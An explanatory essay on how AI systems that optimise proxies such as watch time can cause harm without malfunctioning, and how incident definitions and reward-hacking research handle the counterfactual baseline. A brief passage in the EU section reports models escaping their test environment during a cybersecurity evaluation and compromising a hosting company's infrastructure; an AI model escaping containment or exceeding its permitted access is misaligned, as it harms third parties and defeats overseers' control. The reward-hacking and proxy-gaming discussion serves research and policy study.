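# The counterfactual baseline problem: recognising harm when an AI system optimises the wrong objective

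## Objective failures and how they differ from malfunctions

Many AI systems choose outputs that score well on a metric, such as clicks, minutes watched, costs or user ratings. The metric stands in for a purpose that is hard to measure, and a system can score very well while serving that purpose badly. The counterfactual baseline problem is the difficulty of deciding whether such a system has harmed anyone, because a claim of harm needs a comparison with an outcome that nobody observed. AI incident reporting, however, which covers events that implicate an AI system in harm, starts from something that somebody observed.

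A system's intended objective is the purpose that people want it to serve. A proxy is the measurable quantity that engineers optimise the system for instead. An objective failure is a bad result from a system that works as built but optimises a proxy that departs from the intended objective. In a malfunction, the system departs from its own specified or documented behaviour.

### Why engineers train systems on proxies

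Part of the reason is that a learning algorithm improves a model by comparing scores, so somebody has to write a function that scores every candidate model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whose title refers to the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, distinguishes two functions. The true goal *G* represents how well a model satisfies its developer's intent, and the measure *M* is a function the algorithm can compute. Developers can't reliably express what they want as an explicit formula for *G*, so training maximises *M*. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same structure for an agent that acts in an environment. One reward function represents the designer's preferences between outcomes, and the agent optimises another that only approximates it.

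Platforms use proxies partly because they are easy to record. A video site logs every click and every minute watched as a by-product of showing videos, but it has no such record of whether viewers thought their time well spent. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement, the usual proxy in recommender systems (the software that picks items for each user), as behaviour that users generate in normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to someone. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) points out that platforms rarely collect data on how much users benefited from the items. Convenience matters even when the only goal is profit. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) found that companies often rely on click-through rates partly because they are easy to get, although many reports show that they capture business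 value poorly.

Engagement carries some information about value, and an explicit "like" carries more than a click. But people also engage for other reasons. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the examples of replying to a post because it makes you angry, clicking on an item to find out what it is, and watching addictive videos out of temptation.

YouTube has publicly described using several proxies for what viewers value. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel, and announced a shift towards time watched. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), but the company kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value. It later decided that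 time watched was also flawed, since people sometimes stay up late watching things they later regret. It began asking users to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Viewers do not rate every video, so a model predicts the missing ratings, and staff check its predictions against real ratings withheld from training.

A predicted survey answer is probably closer to the intended objective than a minute of watch time is, but it is still a proxy. YouTube overrides it in places. For example, a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company does not want to recommend it. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* covers a September 2026 interview in which Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that no metric on its own is a good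 indicator of value.

### A day when the feed crashes and a year when it works

Suppose a company builds a video feed to show people what they find worth watching, and its engineers optimise it for minutes watched. This example is simplified, since YouTube's history shows that a large platform is likely to combine more signals. But *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) describes short-video platforms as optimising watch time and clicks. In its tests, 13 representative recommenders produced lists with about as much depth of content as lists drawn at random. A shallow video can be worth watching, but the result suggests that a system can get better at holding attention without getting better at much else.

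When the feed crashes, users see a blank page, and the servers log when the error began and ended. Everybody knows what the feed should have been doing, because it was doing it the day before. The company can estimate what users lost by comparing the outage with an ordinary day.

In a year when nothing breaks, the model predicts watch time accurately, the rankings load on time, and watch time rises. But users watch more than they are glad to have watched. Someone opens the app for a short break, closes it after midnight, wishes they had gone to bed, and does the same the next week. No log records any of those evenings as an error. The problem also has no start time and no earlier normal state to restore, because the feed has worked this way since launch and no version has ever served the intended objective.

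There is evidence that people regret sessions of this kind. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regret after social media use, found that the gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration alone (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the model included the gap, the independent effect of duration fell to 0.18. Some participants knew that they were overrunning and could not stop, while others noticed only afterwards. This makes the harm harder to detect from the company's own records, because a count of minutes doesn't distinguish time the user planned to spend from time they didn't. The link between overrunning and regret also doesn't show how much of the overrunning comes from the ranking rather than from tiredness or habit.

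### Older versions of the distinction in engineering

Engineers have long known that a system can meet its specification and still fail its users. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) gave the field of reliable computing a standard vocabulary. They define a failure as an event in which the service departs from correct service, an outage as the period of incorrect service that follows, and a restoration as the return to correct service. All three terms apply to the crash of the video feed.

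The bad year only partly fits Avižienis and colleagues' account of failure. They define correct service by what people intend the system to do rather than by the written specification, so a feed that meets its specification can still fail if the specification described the purpose badly. They add that people may recognise such a failure only later, from its consequences, so failures can be "subjective and disputable". By these criteria, the bad year counts as a failure. But they also define a failure as a transition from correct to incorrect service, and a feed that has optimised minutes since its first day never made that transition.

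In safety engineering, Nancy Leveson (2020) argues in *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* that reliability and safety are separate properties. A gun works as well in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, and a chemical plant can make its product very reliably while polluting the land around it. Leveson has studied hundreds of accidents involving software over four decades. She reports that the trouble lay in the requirements, and that none of the accidents came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe ones. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers a related class of hazard in cars, which arises when the specification or performance of a function is insufficient. A separate series of standards covers ordinary faults.

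These precedents support the idea that a system can do damage while working as specified. They are less help with the feed, because most of the damage they deal with is visible. One of Leveson's cases is guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Investigators could see that the flight had gone wrong without a theory of what it should have been like, and they could work backwards from the explosion to the requirements. With the feed, the first dispute is over whether anything went wrong.

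### When the objective is at fault

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls the gap between purpose and proxy misspecification: the design specification, which is what the designer built, does not match the ideal specification, which is what the designer had in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why this gap alone does not make an objective failure. Let π be a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its outputs; for the feed, a policy is a way of ranking videos. Let *G*<sub>H</sub>(π) be the expected value of that policy by the human objective and *G*<sub>S</sub>(π) its expected value by the criterion that the engineers specified. These functions can differ and still put all policies in the same order. If minutes were always exactly twice the worth of what people watched, in some suitable unit, the functions would differ for every policy with any worth, but optimising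 for minutes would still produce the feed that people wanted.

If optimising *G*<sub>S</sub> can select a policy that violates what people intended, the criterion may be defective, but the deployed system may never find that policy. Many bad results also have causes other than the objective. The feed's model might have learned to predict minutes poorly for new users, or a bug might be serving last month's rankings. Either could make the feed worse without the objective being the cause.

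### The comparison behind a claim of harm

To say that the feed made people worse off is to compare the year they had with the year they would have had without it. That second year is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a simple case in which Suzy throws a rock and a window shatters while Billy is tying his shoes. We say that Suzy's throw caused the damage because the window would have stayed whole without it, whereas it would have broken even if Billy had not been tying his shoes.

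Courts apply the same reasoning in the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the supposed cause. This is the basic test of causation in the English law of negligence. The idea is still the natural place to begin, although the encyclopedia entry *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that philosophers have found enough hard cases to doubt that any simple version of it fully captures causation.

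The test is easy to apply to the crash. Without the crash, the feed would have loaded as it did the day before. For the year, the question "what if the company had not optimised the feed for minutes?" has no single answer, because it leaves open what the company would have done instead. The company might have ranked videos by users' ratings, listed them by date, or offered no feed. The encyclopedia gives a similarly ambiguous example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about Caesar's brutality or the weapons he used.

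Whether a system counts as harmful can depend on the baseline, which is the alternative chosen for comparison. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the value that people would get if nobody deployed the system, and note that a system can fall short of the best possible result without being detrimental. For example, a feed could leave its users better off than no feed but worse off than a feed built around what they value.

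### Christiano's account of failure without a breakdown

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an early statement of the worry that AI systems may pursue measurable proxies without visibly breaking down, though Christiano wrote that none of its concerns were novel. Its first part, "You get what you measure", describes a slow decline rather than the stock scenario of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

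Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can use trial and error, testing many ways of persuading him and keeping the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants can't rely on this method, because they can't quickly see whether they have helped. They have to understand why their help would do good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful because it can search through huge numbers of strategies. It therefore widens the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

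Christiano expects people to use proxies for what they want, and expects those proxies to stop tracking it. In one of the post's examples, police forces that reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security end up hiding their failures and coercing citizens. For a while, people can notice such problems and improve the proxy, roughly as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to minutes watched to surveys. Eventually the systems become too complex for that. Even then, Christiano writes, there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that something has gone wrong. In his scenario, people really are getting richer in the meantime, and thoughtful observers are unsure whether the state of affairs is good or bad.

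The post is a forecast about whole societies losing the ability to steer their future, based on reasoning about incentives rather than data. A feed that takes up people's evenings is a far smaller problem and doesn't prove the forecast right. But both cases share the same mechanism, and both lack a moment when somebody could say that the system had failed.

Incident monitoring depends on such moments. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes detection as a continuous watch for signals such as anomalies and threshold-crossing events. Public databases built from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026). Where effects are diffuse, the companies that provide and deploy a system may be unable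 to detect an incident, and detection then relies entirely on reports from the people affected (Sidhu et al., 2026). In the case of the feed, a user would have to suspect that their year had gone worse than it might have, think to blame the ranking, and report it.

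## What incident definitions require someone to observe

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, the EU AI Act's definition of an incident mostly covers systems that depart from the way they should behave. It therefore largely excludes objective failures, because a system that optimises its proxy well is working as built. The OECD and the AI Incident Database both accept harm from such systems. But someone must still identify the harm and connect it to the system, and both steps are hard with the video feed.

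### The wording

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, adopted its definition in 2024. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reproduce it. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a harm on a list. The list covers:

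- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD also defines an AI hazard, which has the same structure except that the system "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms.

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines only a serious incident, which is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list resembles the OECD's but leaves out harm to communities. A larger difference is that the OECD definition covers harm from the "development,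 use or malfunction" of a system, while the EU's requires an "incident or malfunctioning". Harm from using a system therefore qualifies only if something about the system first counts as an incident or malfunction, and the Act doesn't define "incident".

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-governmental project. Its current rules are in version 2 of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, October 2026), which defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. A separate category, the AI issue, holds alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected".

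The table sorts these categories by what somebody has to be able to point to.

| Category | Departure from specified behaviour | Harm that has happened | Is a risk enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Not needed | Needed | No |
| OECD hazard | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Needed, on the draft's interpretation | Needed, or a breach of rights law | No |
| AI Incident Database incident | Not needed | Needed, unless something narrowly prevented it | Only after a near miss |
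| AI Incident Database issue | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |

### The Commission's draft: an incident as a deviation

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. Providers have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these deadlines run from awareness, the duty to report depends on someone at the company noticing that something has happened.

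The European Commission finds that other EU laws generally define incidents by their actual or potential negative consequences. It then adds that an incident is a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance", a condition that does not follow from those definitions.

The phrase resembles wording in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which the draft quotes in a footnote. The regulation covers any "malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device, but it also covers user errors caused by the device's ergonomics, inadequate information from the manufacturer, and "any undesirable side-effect". A drug pump or an implant can have a side effect while working exactly as designed. The draft's sentence about AI incidents has no side-effect clause. If it had one, lost sleep might have counted as a side effect of the feed without anyone having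 to find a fault in the ranking.

The draft defines a malfunction as either "any function of the AI system not performing as intended" or a failure to reach the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. The Act's phrase "incident or malfunctioning" implies that incidents and malfunctions are separate, but the Commission advises against drawing a strict line and gives one set of examples for both: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. To recognise any of these, an observer must compare the system with a correct answer, an earlier level of performance or an expectation, all of which providers usually have.

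An entertainment feed is unlikely to be a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. If the feed were high-risk, its crash would count as an incident or malfunction because it is temporary downtime, but it would have to be reported only if it also caused serious harm. The year without a crash would not count, because the definition requires a "deviation" and the feed maximised minutes, as the company had planned and programmed it to do.

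The feed's critics have a better argument in the words "as intended". If these refer to the purpose people want a system to serve, every objective failure is also a malfunction. Avižienis and colleagues' standard of correct service, which depends on what people intend, would support that interpretation. However, the draft's wording is about a *function* not performing as intended, and the ranking function does what its engineers meant it to do. EU law also tends to let the company define the purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, treats a system's intended purpose as something the provider determines, at least for deciding whether a component serves a safety function.

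Whether the feed malfunctioned could therefore depend on what the company wrote down. If the company described a feed that ranks videos by predicted watch time, the feed performed as intended all year. If it promised videos that people would find worth their time, a critic can argue that the feed malfunctioned, but would still have to show that the videos were not worth it. This gives providers a reason to describe their systems' purpose narrowly.

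### Causation and the user's own errors

Under the draft, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". The European Commission requires only that the harm would probably not have occurred otherwise. Effects can also be indirect. In one example, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

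The word "it" refers to the incident or malfunction, so applying the test means removing the fault and leaving the rest of the system running. This makes the system's specified behaviour the unstated baseline. That baseline suits the medical example, since everyone agrees that the patient should have had a correct analysis. It doesn't suit the feed, because critics object to the specified behaviour itself, which would remain even if an investigator removed every fault.

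The Commission also limits causation to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in ways that the provider could reasonably foresee. It excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. A company that measures how long each session lasts, and trains a model to make sessions longer, can hardly claim that long sessions were unexpected, even if it calls watching past midnight the user's own mistake. The exclusion is therefore probably a smaller obstacle to counting the feed's harm as an incident than the requirement of a deviation.

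The feed's harm would also be hard to classify as "serious". The draft's examples of serious harm to health include life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, lasting impairment, and psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning. A user who regrets spending two evenings a week on the feed would not meet that standard, though one who can no longer hold down a job might. A footnote adds that judgements of seriousness should generally take account of a harm's scale and scope, so a small loss to very many people might count. Even so, all the health examples describe harm to a single patient.

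### Discrimination without a fault

The draft's examples are less strict than its definition. In one, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the candidates who pass. In another, a credit scoring system excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or have names from a certain region.

An AI system can cause harm without malfunctioning. Suppose an employer wants the best candidates but trains a model to pick people who resemble those it hired before. If the earlier hiring was biased, a model that learns its task well will reproduce the bias. The fault lies in the objective, yet the European Commission uses such cases to illustrate what providers should report. One could call each rejection a misclassification, and therefore a deviation, but only by judging the model against the employer's real purpose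 instead of its training target. If the Commission accepts that standard for hiring, it is less clear why the Commission should reject it in other cases.

Discrimination is easier to recognise than a bad feed because the law already prohibits it. An investigator can compare the system's decisions with a legal obligation, without working out how the applicants' careers would otherwise have gone. The investigator can also test the system with two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. It is much harder to name an obligation that a feed breaches when people regret the evenings they spent on it. Even for discrimination, the Commission interprets this part of the definition narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale.

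The draft treats environmental damage similarly, referring to the EU's Environmental Crime Directive, under which the seriousness of damage depends partly on "the baseline condition of the affected environment". Somebody may have measured a river's condition before a spill, but a user who joined the feed years ago has no comparable record of how they would spend their evenings without it.

The claim that definitions require an observed deviation fits the draft's definition of an incident well, but it fits poorly with some of the draft's examples, in which another law provides a standard for the result.

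### Where the EU rules stand

The European Commission's interpretation is still a draft, which was open for comments until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that a final version would follow and expected it to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated in July, lists several sets of guidance that the Commission still has to publish, such as those on classifying high-risk systems and monitoring systems after sale, but has no entry for guidance on Article 73. The definition of an incident as a deviation could therefore still change.

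The European Union also changed the Act's dates in July 2026. The main requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 73 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, as has every other provision without a date of its own. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended text.

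On paper, providers of high-risk systems already have to report serious incidents. This duty probably doesn't bind anyone yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. In practice, reporting will most likely begin in December 2027.

Another amended provision matters more for objective failures. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use are an exception and must comply by August 2030. An objective failure can last for years because nobody changes the design, so a recruitment system that has optimised the wrong target since 2025 could stay outside the reporting duty until its design changes significantly.

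Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The draft guidance does not cover this duty. Even an event with a date, a victim and an intrusion that engineers can trace may be a doubtful case under the Act. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this under the Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

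### Harm from systems that work as built

The OECD's definition covers harm from an AI system's "use" as well as its "malfunction", so a harm can qualify even if nothing broke. The definition also includes a "circumstance", which can last for years and doesn't need a clear beginning.

The OECD's reporting form is similarly flexible. Perset and colleagues chose 29 criteria and made seven mandatory: a title, a description, the system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date of the first known occurrence is optional. Submitters can describe the AI system as a direct cause or as a contributing factor, and the list of system tasks includes recommendation. Someone who wanted to report the feed could enter most of what they knew.

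The submitter would struggle with two of the mandatory fields, the type of harm and the system's relation to it. The form lists psychological harm as a type, and lost sleep is plausibly a harm to health. An evening that someone merely regrets doesn't fit any type on the OECD's list well, unless one stretches "harm to communities" to cover it. To fill in the system's relation to the harm, the submitter would have to believe that the ranking kept people watching, when tiredness or habit might have done the same. None of the 29 criteria covers what would have happened with a different design, or with no system at all, so the submitter has to make that comparison privately and enter only the result.

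The feed therefore clearly meets the "circumstance" and "use" parts of the definition. It may not meet the "leads to" part, because evidence about the cause is lacking, or its effects may not count as one of the listed harms, if people lost only time.

The AI Incident Database is more explicit about systems like this one. Atherton and McGregor name "a harmful ranking or recommendation" as one way a system can be implicated in harm. They also include misuse of a tool that worked as designed, such as a scammer using a deepfake generator. But they normally exclude routine downtime, so if thousands of people cannot reach a chatbot for an afternoon, that is not an incident unless somebody documents a consequential harm.

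The EU draft and the AI Incident Database would therefore treat the two halves of the video feed example in opposite ways. The draft would count the crash as an incident or malfunction, but it would usually be out of scope for the database. The draft's definition excludes the year of overwatching, but the database's editors could in principle accept harm from it.

Editors would apply their own but-for test, asking whether the specific harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The hidden baseline differs from the Commission's because the test removes the system's contribution instead of a fault, so editors can apply it to a system that has no faults. The system also doesn't have to be the sole or main cause. Suppose someone watched the feed until two in the morning and slept through a job interview.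 They would not have watched those videos without the feed, but they might have stayed up with a television series. An editor would have to guess whether they would have missed the interview anyway, and the guide requires only a probable answer.

### The need for an event

Before it gets that far, a report has to pass the first of Atherton and McGregor's five questions, which is whether there is a specific event. The others are whether an AI system is identifiable, whether it is causally implicated, whether there is harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. In the case of the feed, the system is easy to identify. The requirement for a specific event is the hardest to meet, because "a general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough".

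This excludes most of what researchers could learn about the feed. *Before You Scroll Again*, which linked regret to staying longer than planned, describes a pattern across many people and sessions. The database's editors classify an aggregate study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. They also exclude ordinary friction, such as a user's annoyance, and would probably count a single late night as friction.

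The requirement is flexible, however. A traceable series of occurrences can count as one event. For a harm that develops over time, editors use the date it first occurred, such as the earliest documented decision by a discriminatory system. If they can't establish that date, they can use the date of a lawsuit or complaint, then the first public report of harm, and finally the publication date of their main source.

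A slow harm can therefore become an incident when a particular person complains about it. A parent might sue the company, alleging that the feed kept their daughter awake for most of a school year and that she became ill. The complaint would supply a harmed person, a system, a period and a filing date. Because the database records allegations, the editors don't have to wait for the court to rule. If a million other users lose the same amount of sleep and none of them complains, the editors have nothing to enter. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) says that in most cases the decision depends on whether someone is alleging that a report meets the stricter criteria for an incident.

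A large experiment that randomly assigned users to different feeds could show quite convincingly that one of them makes people sleep less, yet it would go into the database as an issue. The parent's lawsuit would go in as an incident, although it is much weaker evidence that the feed caused anything, since one girl's illness could have many causes. This rule is sensible for an archive of events, but it makes the number of incidents a poor guide to how much harm objective failures do.

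### Harms that have yet to be detected

The database added a separate category called "issues" in 2022 because reports that did not qualify as incidents had piled up in its review queue. McGregor and colleagues call the definition of an incident "eventy", meaning that a risk must become a harm to qualify. They compare issues to vulnerabilities in computer security. Their examples include an altered stop sign that fools image recognition, which nobody had yet exploited, and an "AI prosecutor" in China that had not yet harmed a defendant.

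Those harms lie in the future, whereas any harm from the feed has already happened, to people who don't know that the ranking caused it. The feed counts as an issue only because the definition covers harms that have yet to occur *or be detected*. The category therefore includes both harms that may never happen and harms that have happened but that nobody has identified.

The OECD's hazard category has no such extension. It covers systems that could plausibly lead to an incident, so someone could report the feed as a hazard by arguing that it may eventually make users ill. If the feed made users ill last year, that was an incident under the OECD's definition even if nobody noticed, but someone has to detect the harm before they can report it.

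None of these institutions requires every relevant outcome to be observed. Atherton and McGregor count it as near harm when a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power before anyone is hurt, or when a bank employee stops a voice-cloning scam before the victim transfers the money. Both records depend on a claim about harm that did not happen. Editors can accept that claim because a visible chain of events led almost to the harm and something outside the system interrupted it. If the robot had detected its own abnormal movement and shut itself down, they would usually not count the event as near harm.

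With the feed, the outcome that did not happen is the better one. No chain of events came close to producing a year of well-spent evenings before something interrupted it, so an editor has much less to reason from.

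## The alternatives an outcome can be compared with

Whether the video feed made someone's year worse depends on what that year is compared with, and under at least one reasonable comparison the feed made it better.

The following invented numbers give the feed's daily value per user, where value means how far users judge their time well spent. Having no feed is worth 0, because the scale counts only what the feed adds to whatever people would otherwise have done with their evenings. The previous version, which also ranked videos by predicted minutes but used a less accurate model, was worth 5. Engineers then improved the model, people watched for longer, and the value fell to 4. With the data and budget it had, the company could have built a feed worth 6. A feed that served the intended objective perfectly would be worth 7.

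| Alternative | Value | The current version, at 4, is |
|---|---|---|
| No service | 0 | 4 better |
| Previous version | 5 | 1 worse |
| Best feasible alternative | 6 | 2 worse |
| Intended objective fully optimised | 7 | 3 worse |

All four rows are true of the same feed on the same day. A company that says its feed improves people's lives and a critic who says it wastes their time could agree on every number in the table.

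Part of the order is fixed. The best feasible alternative is worth at least as much as keeping the previous version or closing the feed, because the company could have done either, and the full optimum is worth at least as much as anything feasible. But having no service isn't necessarily the worst outcome. If the feed were bad enough, the top row would show a loss too.

These values are averages, which can hide losses even after everyone has agreed on a baseline. An average gain of 4 might mean that every user gains 4, or that half gain 10 and half lose 2. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example in which a disease kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so they look equally good compared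 with no treatment. But the first treatment kills no one, while 10% of patients given the second die when they would have lived untreated.

### The gap between the intended objective and the proxy

The bottom row of the table is the comparison that the idea of an objective failure most directly suggests. In symbols:

gap = *V*(π<sub>I</sub>) − *V*(π<sub>P</sub>)

Here π<sub>I</sub> is the best policy under the intended objective, and π<sub>P</sub> is the best policy under the proxy. *V* is a policy's expected value on the intended objective, averaged over users and chance. For the feed, the gap is 7 − 4 = 3.

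Both terms use *V*. The proxy determines which policy goes into the second term, but neither term includes the number of minutes watched, so you can't tell from a rise in watch time alone whether the gap has grown. The gap can't be negative, because no policy scores higher than π<sub>I</sub> on the intended objective. It can be zero even when the proxy is wrong about every video, as in the earlier case where minutes were always twice the worth of what people watched.

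*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this formula to define misspecification. A proxy is misspecified if the policy that is best by the proxy has a lower true value, by any amount, than the best policy overall.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a similar-looking but different definition, in which the problem occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true value of some action in some situation. An example would be a video that people watch for twenty minutes and get almost nothing from. This definition needs no alternative policy, but it does need watch time and true value to be on the same scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the difference between proxy and true value changes with the proxy's units. If the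 company counted seconds instead of minutes, the overestimate would become much larger even though the video's effect on viewers stayed the same.

The gap between an outcome's value and the value it could have had doesn't show how high or low either value is. A feed worth 4 that could be worth 7 has the same gap as a feed worth −2 that could be worth 1, but users of the second feed would be better off without it.

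### Baselines in definitions of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when the system does well by its proxy reward but badly by the true one. They disagree about how to define "badly", mostly about which baseline to compare the outcome with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, measure losses from the state of the world when optimisation begins. One of their examples is a content feed whose designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The feed starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement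 quality.

Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below zero. The starting total is 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four amounts are 5. A check at that point would show an improvement of 4. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero and the other two are at about 7.1. The total is then about 14.1, which is 1.9 lower than at the start and 5.9 lower than with the best mix.

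Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot has the same shape, with an early gain followed by a fall below the starting level. They also prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, provided that gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in others and that the attributes missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The starting state differs from no service because the world would have kept changing without the system. Marklund and colleagues calculate the difference in a toy world where people gradually improve their surroundings. If everything stayed as it was when the AI became available, the value would be about 4.1. People's continued efforts without the AI add about 3.7, for a total of 7.8. A system that delivered a value of 6 would therefore look beneficial compared with the starting state but detrimental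 compared with no service. A user who joined the feed five years ago might have taken up the guitar by now without it, and a record of their evenings just before they joined wouldn't show that.

A baseline without the AI system can still include people doing the work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The paper's baseline is the grid as people already run it, rather than a blackout.

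*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares pairs of policies instead of fixing a baseline. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a switch that raises the proxy reward can't make the owner worse off, even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen.

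The feed's two versions are a hackable pair, since the current one gets more minutes and is worth less. However, this definition describes a relationship between two objectives and can apply even if nobody deploys either policy. It is also very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose from all possible policies, including partly random ones, a proxy is safe from reversals only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the rewards is the same for every policy.

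The result is less bleak for a system with a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, a theorem that such a system always has an imperfect but unhackable proxy. The correction excludes the special case in which the policies' visit counts, which record how often each situation and action comes up, all lie on one line. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a proxy. In practice, almost any proxy for a feed will be hackable, so hackability is a warning about the design but doesn't show that users lost anything.

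Another approach is to compare each version of a system with the one before it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines an update as inducing reward hacking if it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The feed's last update did this, raising watch time while the value fell from 5 to 4. The previous version is a convenient baseline because the company has run both versions. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an exploit can be present from the beginning, in which case there is no drop to find. Small recoveries can also mislead. If the next version of the feed were worth 4.5, the company could truthfully announce an improvement even though users were still worse off than two versions earlier.

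*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy, called the base policy, as its baseline. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces, which rules out objectives that were never sensible stand-ins. The paper's reasoning is that, when reward hacking occurs, the designer might have done better to use the base policy.

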